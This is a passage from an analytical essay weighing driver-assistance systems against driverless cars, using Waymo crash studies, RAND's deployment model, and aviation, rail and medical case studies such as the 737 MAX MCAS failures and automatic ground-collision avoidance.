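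With only two injury claims, the true reduction compared with newer cars could be anywhere from about 64% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. For property damage, the range is 73% to 94%. Injured people can also bring claims long after a crash. Waymo employees co-wrote the paper.

Liability claims mostly arise when the insured car is at fault, so a crash in which another driver hits a Waymo taxi from behind rarely adds to Waymo's count. The study therefore measures how often Waymo's cars harm other people, which is narrower than how often people get hurt in crashes involving those cars.

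The results may not transfer to other places either. Jang built a model that predicts Waymo's crash rate in a city by combining the city's own record with the average for all four cities in the data. The city's own record received only 12% to 46% of the weight because, even with Waymo's mileage, the figures for a single city are noisy. An insurer pricing a new service in Boston would have no local record, and each software release changes the risk.

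The Swiss Re study still seems to be the only one with a benchmark of newer cars, although Waymo has since driven more than ten times as far. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) makes a rough update possible. It links every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to police crash reports. Carmakers added features such as AEB, adaptive cruise control and lane-departure warning to different versions of the same model in different years. The paper compares those versions to separate the effect of the features from most other differences between cars, and finds that the features reduced the risk of any crash by 11% to 14%.

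If every human driver in the IIHS study had 14% fewer crashes, their rate would fall from 4.06 to 3.49 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would then be 63% lower than theirs instead of 68%. The right adjustment could be smaller, because some of those drivers already had the features, or larger, because AEB has improved since 2018.

The AAA Foundation estimated that the main driver-assistance features could help in about 40% of crashes. Assuming the same share applies on city streets, human drivers would still crash almost twice as often as Waymo's cars even if the features prevented all of those crashes.

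### Where the difference comes from

The gap between assisted drivers and driverless cars is wide even for rear-end collisions, which AEB is best at preventing. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's taxis ran into another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers. AEB cuts these crashes by 49%. For every 100 such crashes by drivers without AEB, drivers with it would therefore have 51 and Waymo's taxis about 9.

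Some types of crash that most guards hardly address also make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types for all American driverless operators with the mix for human drivers. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars, and the share involving a single vehicle was at most 56% as large. Because these are shares of crashes, they don't show how often the cars crash. Jang also used a language model to classify the reports and could not fully check its classification of the turning crashes.

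Carmakers are trying to extend AEB to intersections. Automotive Fleet reported in November 2026 on tests of four new models by the motoring organisation AAA. AEB prevented collisions in standard intersection scenarios, but three of the four cars crashed in other tests.

### Benefit per mile and benefit to a country

A feature with a modest effect on each car can prevent many crashes nationally if enough cars have it. Suppose 30% of all crashes are front-to-rear, 60% of cars have automatic emergency braking (AEB), and AEB prevents 49% of the front-to-rear crashes those cars would otherwise cause. The national total then falls by about 9% (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.49). If driverless cars crash 68% less per mile, they would have to do about 13% of all driving (9/68) to prevent as many crashes.

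The 60% is slightly above the current share. HLDI forecast that 43% of registered vehicles would have AEB in 2026, and the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, cites a forecast of 55% for 2029. These vehicles' share of miles driven is probably higher, since people tend to drive newer cars more. The 30% is a round number but a reasonable one, since the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that rear-end crashes were almost half of two-vehicle crashes in 2012.

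Rear-end crashes matter less when the outcome measured is serious injury or death. The NTSB counted 1,705 deaths from rear-end crashes in 2012, about 5% of all road deaths. The table shows the results of the same calculation under different assumptions.

| Outcome | Cars with guards | National reduction from guards | Reduction per driverless mile | Driverless share needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
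| All crashes | 43% | 6% | 68% | 9% |
| All crashes | 60% | 9% | 68% | 13% |
| All crashes | 100% | 15% | 68% | 22% |
| Serious-injury crashes, if 10% are front-to-rear | 60% | 2.5% | 95% | 3% |
| Deaths, counting AEB only | 60% | 1.3% | 80% (assumed) | 2% |
| Deaths, using the Texas results | 60% | 10% | 80% (assumed) | 13% |

The two rows for deaths differ because Maheshri and colleagues found that assistance features cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about a third but had only a small, uncertain effect on other fatal crashes. If half of all deaths occur in single-vehicle crashes, equipping 60% of cars would prevent about 10% of deaths.

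That is much more than the PARTS results for lane features suggest, though it is compatible with NHTSA's estimate for lane keeping in fatal crashes. The better-equipped Texas cars may also have had better headlights or other safety equipment. How much driving a driverless fleet must do to prevent as many deaths as guards do depends mainly on which of these studies is right.

Waymo is far below any of these shares. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), an estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. Waymo's 4 million miles a week are about 0.006% of that and would have to grow about 2,000-fold to reach 13%. Human drivers would have about two deaths a year over Waymo's distance at the national rate, so the taxis can save at most about two lives a year, while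 NHTSA expects its AEB rule to save at least 362.

In this calculation, each driverless mile replaces one human mile, but taxis also drive empty between passengers. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. If half of the taxis' miles were empty, replacing one human mile would take two taxi miles, and the reduction in crashes would fall from 68% to 36%. Taxis would then have to replace about 25% of human driving to prevent as many crashes as AEB in 60% of cars. Privately owned driverless cars might drive empty less often.

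The rows for serious injuries and deaths are also based on the assumption that driverless cars would do equally well on freeways and rural roads, where Waymo has no comparable record.

### The case for assistance first

People drive well most of the time. In 2025, Americans drove about 91 million miles for each traffic death. A system that guards against the driver's mistakes leaves that competence in place, while a driverless car has to reproduce it, including in situations its designers did not foresee. Gill Pratt has made a similar argument for Toyota's Guardian.

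RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) attributes more than 90% of crashes to human error, which is the usual objection to keeping a human driver. But that percentage leaves out the crashes people avoid, and a machine that removes human errors can add its own. Waymo's record largely resolves these doubts for mapped city streets, but not for freeways, where its taxis kept driving into closed lanes.

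A guard system, such as automatic emergency braking, also needs to act correctly only in emergencies, though carmakers would object that it must do nothing the rest of the time. Phantom braking, when a car brakes for no reason, is a real problem, but the PARTS data showed no sign that it caused many crashes. When a driverless car makes a mistake, nobody on board is ready to correct it.

The practical argument for driver assistance is that the features are cheap and now come in almost every new car. The AAA Foundation's *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* projects how many deaths these features would prevent in the United States from 2021 to 2050. The National Safety Council reports the study's central estimate as 249,400, with a range from 152,100 to 298,300.

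The central estimate works out at about 8,300 lives saved a year, more than a fifth of current deaths. This looks optimistic compared with the small effects PARTS measured for pedestrian AEB and lane features, although the projection allows for new technology. Even so, the Council notes that annual deaths would stay roughly level.

Driver-assistance systems take decades to reach most cars on the road, and privately owned driverless cars would spread just as slowly. Driverless taxis could do the same amount of driving with fewer cars because each one drives so much. Waymo's fleet of about 4,500 cars covers roughly 46,000 miles per car a year, around four times as much as a typical private car. At that rate, about 9 million taxis could do 13% of American driving. Americans buy more new cars than that each year, but no company is close to having a fleet that large.

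### The case for replacement

Speeding, drunk or exhausted drivers cause many road deaths. Alcohol and speeding are each involved in about three in ten American road deaths, according to NHTSA. David Harkey of IIHS said Waymo has an advantage because human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention".

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that assistance has already been tried and that current methods can do little more to improve safety. It notes that the American road death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, despite automatic emergency braking (AEB) and other improvements.

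The death rate is weak evidence for that conclusion. Only 18% of registered vehicles had AEB in 2021, and rear-end crashes cause about 5% of deaths, so AEB could have lowered total deaths by only about 0.4% by then. Larger changes in how people drove would have hidden an effect of that size. The death rate also did not stay flat. Deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, for unclear reasons, and Axios reports that the year's death rate was the second lowest on record.

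A better argument is that assistance features often act too late to save a driver who is speeding or asleep. The best evidence against this is the estimate by Maheshri and colleagues that these features prevent a third of fatal single-vehicle crashes. Such crashes often involve speed, alcohol or fatigue, so if the estimate is right, the features protect against bad driving more than the argument assumes.

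Other features could act earlier. The European Union has required new cars to have speed assistance since July 2024. The US Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to require technology that detects impaired drivers, but NHTSA missed its 2024 deadline for the rule. European drivers can override speed assistance, so it mainly helps people who speed by accident. A system that stops a drunk person from driving at all would be more effective, but a false alarm could leave a sober person stranded.

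Supporters of replacement conclude that only removing the driver removes these risks, which is true of any trip that a driverless car takes over. The number of lives saved across a country, though, depends on which trips those are. A driverless taxi prevents much more danger when it takes home someone who would otherwise have driven drunk than when it replaces a sober commuter's drive. If the passenger would have taken an ordinary taxi, it prevents no drunk driving. Waymo's crash rates don't show which trips its service replaces.

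### RAND's argument for deploying before perfection

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would cost lives. They built a model of American road deaths and ran 500 scenarios. RAND describes two of them:

- **Early launch:** The cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They become 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of all driving after 40 years. By 2070 they save 1.1 million lives.
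- **Late launch:** Regulators allow the cars only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. They do 80% of all driving after 30 years and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

Early launch saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, mainly because the cars became much safer and more widely used sooner. The first few years contribute little to this gain. With 37,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and do 10% of the driving save about 370 lives annually, while cars that are 90% safer and do 80% of the driving save about 26,600.

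The argument therefore depends on whether selling the cars later would also delay their improvement. Kalra and Groves expected the software to improve faster as the cars drove more miles. That is plausible, but Waymo reduced injury crashes by 82% with a few thousand cars that it owns and controls, so mass sales of mediocre cars may not be necessary for the software to improve.

The 10% threshold is also too low if the alternative is a car with assistance features. The RAND model does not predict how much safer human-driven cars will become, so users must enter their own estimate. In the Texas data, assistance features cut crashes by 11% to 14%. A driverless car that was only 10% safer than the average driver could therefore be slightly more dangerous than the assisted car it replaced.

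Regulators would also need to know when a car had passed the threshold. Kalra conceded in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety." Kalra's earlier work with Paddock had shown how hard it is to prove a car's safety from deaths alone. Consumer Watchdog also points out that the model leaves out hacking, which could affect many cars at once.

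Kalra recognised that a crash could provoke a backlash large enough to stop the industry, and thought the right time to launch was probably between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". The 2023 Cruise crash partly supports the concern about a backlash. It led to the end of General Motors' taxi business, but Waymo kept growing.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics company that develops driverless vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. It said that neither the spouse nor those companies influenced the research.

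### How the two approaches help each other

Safety systems on other cars protect driverless cars, which are usually the ones hit in rear-end crashes. Jang looked at rear-end crashes that involved an injury, an airbag or a tow. Driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind, while cars with human drivers hit and were hit equally often. Leaving out the largest operator gave a similar ratio, though with too few crashes to be sure.

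Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Jang's ratio implies that another vehicle hit the taxi from behind in about 78 of them. If automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents 55% of such crashes, about 32 of the 78 would not have happened had all cars used it, rather than 43%. That would remove about a sixth of Waymo's injury crashes without any change to the taxis' software.

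Braking that comes too late to prevent a crash can still protect people in both cars. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) cites a simulation by Kusano and Gabler (2012) in which collision warning and automatic braking reduced the number of belted drivers with moderate or worse injuries by 29% to 50%. Much of this reduction came from lower impact speeds.

Combining the two approaches would also give nearly the sum of their separate national benefits. In the earlier example, AEB in 60% of cars would prevent about 9% of crashes, as would driverless cars doing 13% of the driving. Together they would prevent about 16%. Guards such as AEB would keep working on roads outside the driverless cars' operating limits.

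Maheshri and colleagues treat the success of driver assistance as credible evidence that full automation will make roads safer. That success does show that sensors and software can respond usefully in real traffic. But a human driver handles everything an assistance system misses, so a system that assists very well could still drive very poorly on its own.

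## Assistance and replacement in aircraft and trains

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than drivers, and their accident records mostly support the findings from driving. Guards have prevented many crashes, although a badly designed one on the Boeing 737 MAX caused two crashes that killed 346 people. Airline crews who supervise automation have far more training than car drivers, but some have missed its failures. Machines have fully replaced the operator mainly on metro lines, where the tracks are closed to other vehicles and pedestrians.

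### Ground-proximity warning

In the early 1970s, crews regularly flew working airliners into mountains or water without realising the danger. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). The first ground-proximity warning system used a downward-pointing radar and sounded an alarm if the ground was getting closer too fast. The United States required it on airliners from 1974. *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*, a guide from the business-aviation association NBAA, puts fatal CFIT crashes among large passenger aircraft at about 3.5 a year before the requirement and 2 a year soon afterwards.

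A ground-proximity alarm that relies on downward-pointing radar cannot detect a steep slope ahead. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after its alarm sounded, killing 159 people. An enhanced system, introduced in 1996, compares the aircraft's position and flight path with a stored map of terrain and obstacles, so it can warn much earlier. *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report, cites two studies which found that the enhanced system could have prevented 95% to 100% of the crashes they analysed. The FAA made it compulsory on most turbine-powered aeroplanes by 2005.

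Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) crashes among large jets has fallen by 94% in 20 years. Over the same period, the share of flights without terrain warning and a modern navigation computer fell from 32% to 1%, a drop of 97%. We would expect such similar declines if nearly all the crashes happened to aircraft without this equipment. But better navigation also keeps crews from getting lost, so the warnings can't account for the whole improvement. The figures also exclude propeller aircraft, and IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, records a turboprop CFIT crash that killed 48 people in 2025.

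Ground-proximity warning succeeded despite a high share of false alarms. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) uses data from the manufacturer, Honeywell, on more than 18 million flights. Only about 2% of the alerts from the terrain map came from a premature descent or from flying towards terrain or an obstacle. In 44% of cases, the destination runway was missing from the system's database, often because the airline had not updated it. The system is still useful because alarms are rare on any one flight and climbing in response is nearly always safe. IATA tells crews flying at night or in cloud to act at once, without working out why the alarm sounded.

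Crews don't always obey terrain warnings. In 2012, the captain of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched the warning off, apparently because he thought the map was wrong. The aircraft hit a mountain and all 45 people on board died. Investigators calculated that the crew could have avoided the crash by reacting within 24 seconds of the first warning.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

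Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain. Fighter pilots can black out in a tight turn, and a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, therefore flies the escape maneuver itself. It predicts the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

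Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a collision avoidance system that acted too early would interfere with their missions, and they could switch it off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the designers therefore ranked three rules: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and then avoid collisions, which was the system's purpose.

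To set the threshold, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety to help show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Engineers compared the moment each pilot pulled up with the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. The interval between the two is the "nuisance budget", within which the system can act without annoying the pilot or letting the aircraft hit the ground. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot, told Aviation Today (2018) that an alert pilot would have reacted at least 1.5 seconds before it was too late. After that point, the system can act on the assumption that something is wrong with the pilot. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can wait that long only at low speeds.

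Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes the rescue of a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. An instructor in another aircraft was radioing him to recover when the F-16 rolled upright and climbed.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. These counts may be out of date, because the total had reached eight pilots by 2018 and Lockheed Martin's head in Israel still gave 13 in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system (NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026)).

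The evidence consists of individual cases, without the comparison groups available for AEB. But an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would almost certainly have crashed without the system. We could not tell from the counts whether other pilots have started to take more risks. Lyons and colleagues raise this possibility because two arrows on the pilot's display come together as the system prepares to act, showing pilots how close to the ground they can get before it does.

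The same design works less well in small civilian aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025) tested a version that prevented 98.5% of collisions across more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But in records of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily on over 30%, especially around airports. Pilots have to fly towards the ground to land, so the system needs a better way to distinguish a landing from an impending crash.

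### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. When the aircraft met the oncoming air at a steep angle, the engines tended to push the nose up further. This could bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing said its purpose was to make the MAX handle like older 737s. MCAS took the form of a guard, because it did nothing until a sensor indicated a steep angle.

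An early version of MCAS also required a second sign of danger, a high g-force. Boeing later extended the system to lower speeds, dropped the g-force requirement and raised the limit on each movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could then set off a much stronger response.

Indonesian investigators reconstructed what happened to Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018:

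1. Mechanics had installed a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on the next flight, but the crew cut the electric power to the tail controls and landed safely.
2. The following morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft. The false reading set off a stall alarm and warnings about speed and altitude.
3. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS became active and pushed the nose down.
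4. The captain raised the nose with switches on the control column. This interrupted MCAS but also reset it, and five seconds later it could act again.
5. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after take-off. The crew cut the power to the tail controls, as Boeing had instructed pilots to do after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail with the manual wheel. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

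A comparison with Auto GCAS shows which conditions for a good guard MCAS broke.

| Condition | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| It detects danger reliably | Combines navigation, aircraft performance and terrain data | Used one angle sensor, although the aircraft had two |
| It acts briefly and then stops | Returns control once the aircraft is safe | Acted again after each correction |
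| Its action is safe even if the alarm is false | Climbs away from the ground | Pushed the nose down, even at low altitude |
| The person can override it | Has a pilot override | Continued when the pilot pulled back on the column |
| The person understands it | Shows when it is about to act | Did not appear in the pilots' manual |

The lack of a safe default action made the other faults much more dangerous. When AEB brakes unnecessarily, it usually causes only a fright, but a false activation of MCAS could start a fatal dive. MCAS therefore needed to be far more reliable than AEB, yet it had no second sensor to check the first.

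It is harder to decide how much power a pilot should have to override a guard. According to NLR, a Dutch aerospace institute, the Auto GCAS test team at first let pilots override the system at any time. The team reconsidered after finding that even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum safe height. An override is more important when a false intervention is dangerous, as it was with MCAS.

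Boeing had counted on pilots to correct a malfunction of the automated safeguard within seconds, but before the first crash they did not know the system existed. In 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing had not tested its assumption about pilots' responses with all the alarms that a failed sensor would set off. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the unmodified design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

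American and French investigators argued that the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's mistakes, such as leaving the engines at high power. Better flying might have saved the aircraft, but pilots should not have to fly exceptionally well to stop a safety system from causing a crash. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once per event and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

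### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

An autopilot flies most of a typical airline journey while two pilots supervise. This arrangement has a very good record, with 0.09 fatal accidents per million jet flights in 2025, according to Airbus. But airline pilots have advantages that car drivers lack. They can check each other, they usually have more than a few seconds to respond, and they practise emergencies. The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years, according to Ong, Merle and colleagues. Their paper, *Flight rules for clinical AI*, proposes similar training for doctors.

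Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed in June 2009 despite these advantages. Ice crystals blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It fell for about three and a half minutes, and all 228 people on board died. The speed readings had returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The crew had to take over an unfamiliar task when the automation failed, as Bainbridge had warned.

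The crew also lost the A330's stall protection, which normally prevents a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall, because it depended on the same speed data as the autopilot. A separate stall alarm worked at first, but stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall. Cars may have a similar weakness if AEB and lane centering rely on the same camera.

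In July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 misunderstood automation that was working as designed. The pilot's actions put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled speed as their Boeing 777 approached San Francisco, but the crew believed it still did. The aircraft slowed to about 34 knots below its target speed and hit a seawall short of the runway, killing three people. A NASA document quotes the NTSB's finding that a low-speed warning about 11 seconds before impact left too little time to recover. Asiana had encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB recommended that they fly by hand more often.

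Regulators had begun to worry about manual skills before the Asiana crash. In January 2013, the FAA issued non-binding advice urging airlines to let pilots fly by hand on suitable routine flights. Later that year, it required simulator training for rare emergencies, including recovering from full stalls and flying with unreliable speed readings. The requirement was partly a response to a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, that was caused by a stall. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

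It is hard to tell how much this training has helped. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents fell by 72% over 20 years. It attributes much of this fall to the kind of protection that Flight 447 lost, because the rate is 91% lower in the generation of aircraft with that protection than in the previous generation. These aircraft are newer in other ways too, and Airbus made most of them. Still, the comparison suggests that guards may have done as much as training to make supervised automation safe. In private flying, where training is less demanding, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a warning that over-reliance on autopilots and declining manual skills still contribute to fatal crashes.

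### Landing without a pilot

Some airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, but only on suitably equipped runways, within set wind limits and with the crew watching. Garmin's emergency autoland, which the FAA first approved for a small aircraft in 2020, can land without a pilot's help. It starts when a passenger presses a button or the system detects that the pilot is not responding. It then chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, and stops the engine.

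Garmin reported the first use in a real emergency in December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system activated automatically and landed the aircraft. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and they chose to leave it on, so they were supervising it.

One landing is little evidence of reliability, but the system doesn't have to match a healthy pilot to be useful. If it landed safely nine times in ten, it would save most aircraft whose only pilot had collapsed, but it would crash one flight in ten if it replaced pilots on everyday flights.

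### Airliners with fewer pilots

Manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot sleep during cruise while the other flies alone, with single-pilot flights as a possible later step. Under these plans, one pilot would supervise the automation instead of two. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, commissioned a study of whether the first step could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Researchers ran the study's experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024, covering both normal flight and system failures.

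EASA concluded that with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It identified five concerns: detecting that the lone pilot is incapacitated, drowsiness, grogginess after being woken, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as using the toilet. The Air France crash illustrates the problem of relying on a colleague who is resting. The captain left for a scheduled break a few minutes before the autopilot disconnected and returned about a minute and a half after it did, when the aircraft had already stalled.

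The conclusion is that nobody has shown such flights would be as safe, not that they would be more dangerous. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead. EASA plans to develop cockpits that monitor the crew's alertness and to test them first on flights with two pilots.

Airline safety is also a much harder benchmark to meet than driving safety. Airlines have 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights. By the method Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars, an automated aircraft would need about 33 million flights without a fatal accident to show equivalent safety. The world's large jets made 35.2 million flights in 2025. Regulators therefore have to rely mainly on simulators, engineering analysis and less serious incidents.

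### Driverless metros and positive train control

Replacement has a much longer record in rail. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. By 2018, more than 40 cities had fully automated metro lines, with about 1,000 kilometres of track in total, according to the International Association of Public Transport.

A metro is much easier to automate than a car. The train does not steer, and a central system tracks the other trains, so no camera has to identify them. Fences, tunnels and often platform doors keep people off the track. The main calculation is how much clear track the train needs to stop, which is about 250 metres at 80 km/h with braking of 1 m/s². Stopping is also safer than on a freeway, because the signalling system holds back the train behind.

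The trains still depend on correct data. In 2009, a track circuit in Washington, D.C., failed to detect a stationary train, and a train under automatic control with an operator on board ran into it. The operator applied the emergency brake too late, and nine people died. In Osaka in 1993, a driverless train failed to stop at a terminus and injured more than 200 people. Handing control back to people can be dangerous too. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an employee manually driving an empty train on a normally driverless line hit a train full of passengers, injuring more than 200.

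Driverless metros have a good overall safety record, but it is hard to separate the effect of removing the driver from that of the platform doors and modern signalling that often come with it. These metros also have a protection system, separate from the software that drives the train, which applies the brakes if the train exceeds its speed limit or gets too close to another.

American railways use a similar safeguard, positive train control (PTC), but keep the driver. Congress required it on many main lines in 2008, after a commuter train whose driver was texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. PTC combines the train's position, speed and weight with data about the track and signals to calculate where braking must begin. If the driver ignores its warning, it stops the train. It is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments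 caused by speeding, entry into work zones and movement through wrongly set points. The railways finished installing it on about 57,500 miles of route in December 2020.

The NTSB has identified more than 150 accidents since 1969 that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented, which killed about 300 people. In 2015, an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph, more than twice the limit, and eight people died. Amtrak had similar protection elsewhere on the route but had not yet activated it at that curve. These cases show that PTC addresses real errors, but the conclusion that it could have prevented them is a judgement about past crashes, not a measurement of how well it works in service.

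A safety system can work well and still cost more than it is worth if the people it protects seldom make the mistake it corrects. Three hundred deaths in about 50 years is only six a year, and the Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that positive train control would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. By contrast, NHTSA estimated the benefits of its automatic emergency braking rule at 17 to 21 times the cost.

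More than nine in ten deaths on American railways involve trespassers or people at level crossings, and positive train control (PTC) is not designed to detect them. Driverless metros avoid most such deaths by keeping people off the track, which would work just as well with a human driver.

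## What medicine must share with driving for assistance to carry over

Guards such as automatic emergency braking (AEB) have made driving safer, so it is natural to expect that guards would make medicine safer too. The argument has three steps:

1. Guards prevent many crashes.
2. Medicine resembles driving in the ways that make guards work.
3. Guards should therefore prevent many medical errors.

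Crash data support the first step. The second is less certain, partly because medicine includes jobs as different as adjusting insulin and diagnosing chest pain, and some of these jobs may resemble driving while others don't.

### Six conditions for a good guard

A guard does good when it catches a mistake and does harm when it steps in for nothing. Its average benefit per case is roughly

m × c × H − f × h

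Here m is the share of cases in which the person makes a dangerous mistake, c is the share of those mistakes the guard catches, and H is the harm each caught mistake would have done. The guard intervenes needlessly in a share f of cases and does harm h each time.

Suppose a doctor makes a dangerous mistake in 1 case in 1,000, and a guard catches 90% of these mistakes but intervenes needlessly in 1 case in 100. Over 10,000 cases, the guard stops 9 mistakes and intervenes needlessly about 100 times. It is worth having only if a needless intervention does less than about one-eleventh as much harm as a mistake. Phantom braking in cars would easily meet that condition, but the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS would not, because its false activations could crash the aircraft.

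Six conditions make the benefit large and the harm small:

1. The danger shows in data that the machine has. Otherwise the guard catches little, however good its software.
2. The machine can recognise the danger with few false alarms.
3. A safe default action exists, so that a false alarm does little harm.
4. The person is usually right and errs mainly through lapses. If the person were often wrong, the guard would have to step in so often that it was doing the job. People also accept correction of a slip more readily than of a considered decision.
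5. The machine's errors are largely independent of the person's. A guard that fails on the same hard cases as the person catches few of the mistakes that matter.
6. Results come back fast enough for engineers to tune the system.

A guard can be weak on one condition if it is strong on another. When dangers are rare, a high share of alarms are false, a problem that *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* also analyses. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can tolerate these false alarms because unnecessary braking seldom hurts anyone.

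People may keep depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better without it, according to the paper *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation*.

### Four medical tasks

The table applies the conditions to four possible guards. The first stops an insulin pump when blood sugar is falling too low, and the second checks doctors' drug orders. The third issues an alert only when a radiologist seems to have missed a cancer on a mammogram, and the fourth only when a doctor seems to have missed a dangerous cause of chest pain.

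| Condition | Blood sugar with a pump | Ordering drugs | Reading a mammogram | Diagnosing chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger shows in the data | Yes: a sensor measures glucose every few minutes | Partly: records list doses and allergies, but often not the doctor's reasons | Mostly: dense tissue hides some cancers | Partly: much depends on the patient's account and on which tests the doctor orders |
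| Few false alarms | Mostly: lying on the sensor can cause false lows | No: many orders that look risky are right for the patient | Partly: cancer is rare among the women screened | No: harmless and deadly causes can look alike |
| Safe default action | Yes, but only briefly | Partly: software can hold an order, but delay can harm | Partly: more tests are fairly safe, but cause worry and sometimes biopsies | No: the treatment for one cause can be dangerous for another |
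| Person usually right, errs by lapses | Mostly: the main lapse is sleeping through a low | Mostly: over 90% of orders are sound, and slips are common | Partly: some misses are oversights, others misjudgements | Partly: many errors are misjudgements |
| Independent errors | Yes: the sensor works while the patient sleeps | Partly: ordering software causes errors of its own | Partly: both work from the same image | No: software relies largely on the doctor's notes |
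| Fast results | Yes: within minutes or hours | Partly: some harm appears late or never gets traced to the drug | No: a missed cancer may take years to appear | Partly: a patient sent home may go to another hospital |

The insulin pump is the closest match to a car. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much insulin can leave them unconscious. *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes how Medtronic's MiniMed 640G pump prevents this. The pump pauses insulin delivery when glucose is no more than 70 mg/dL above the patient's lower limit and the software predicts that it will be within 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes.

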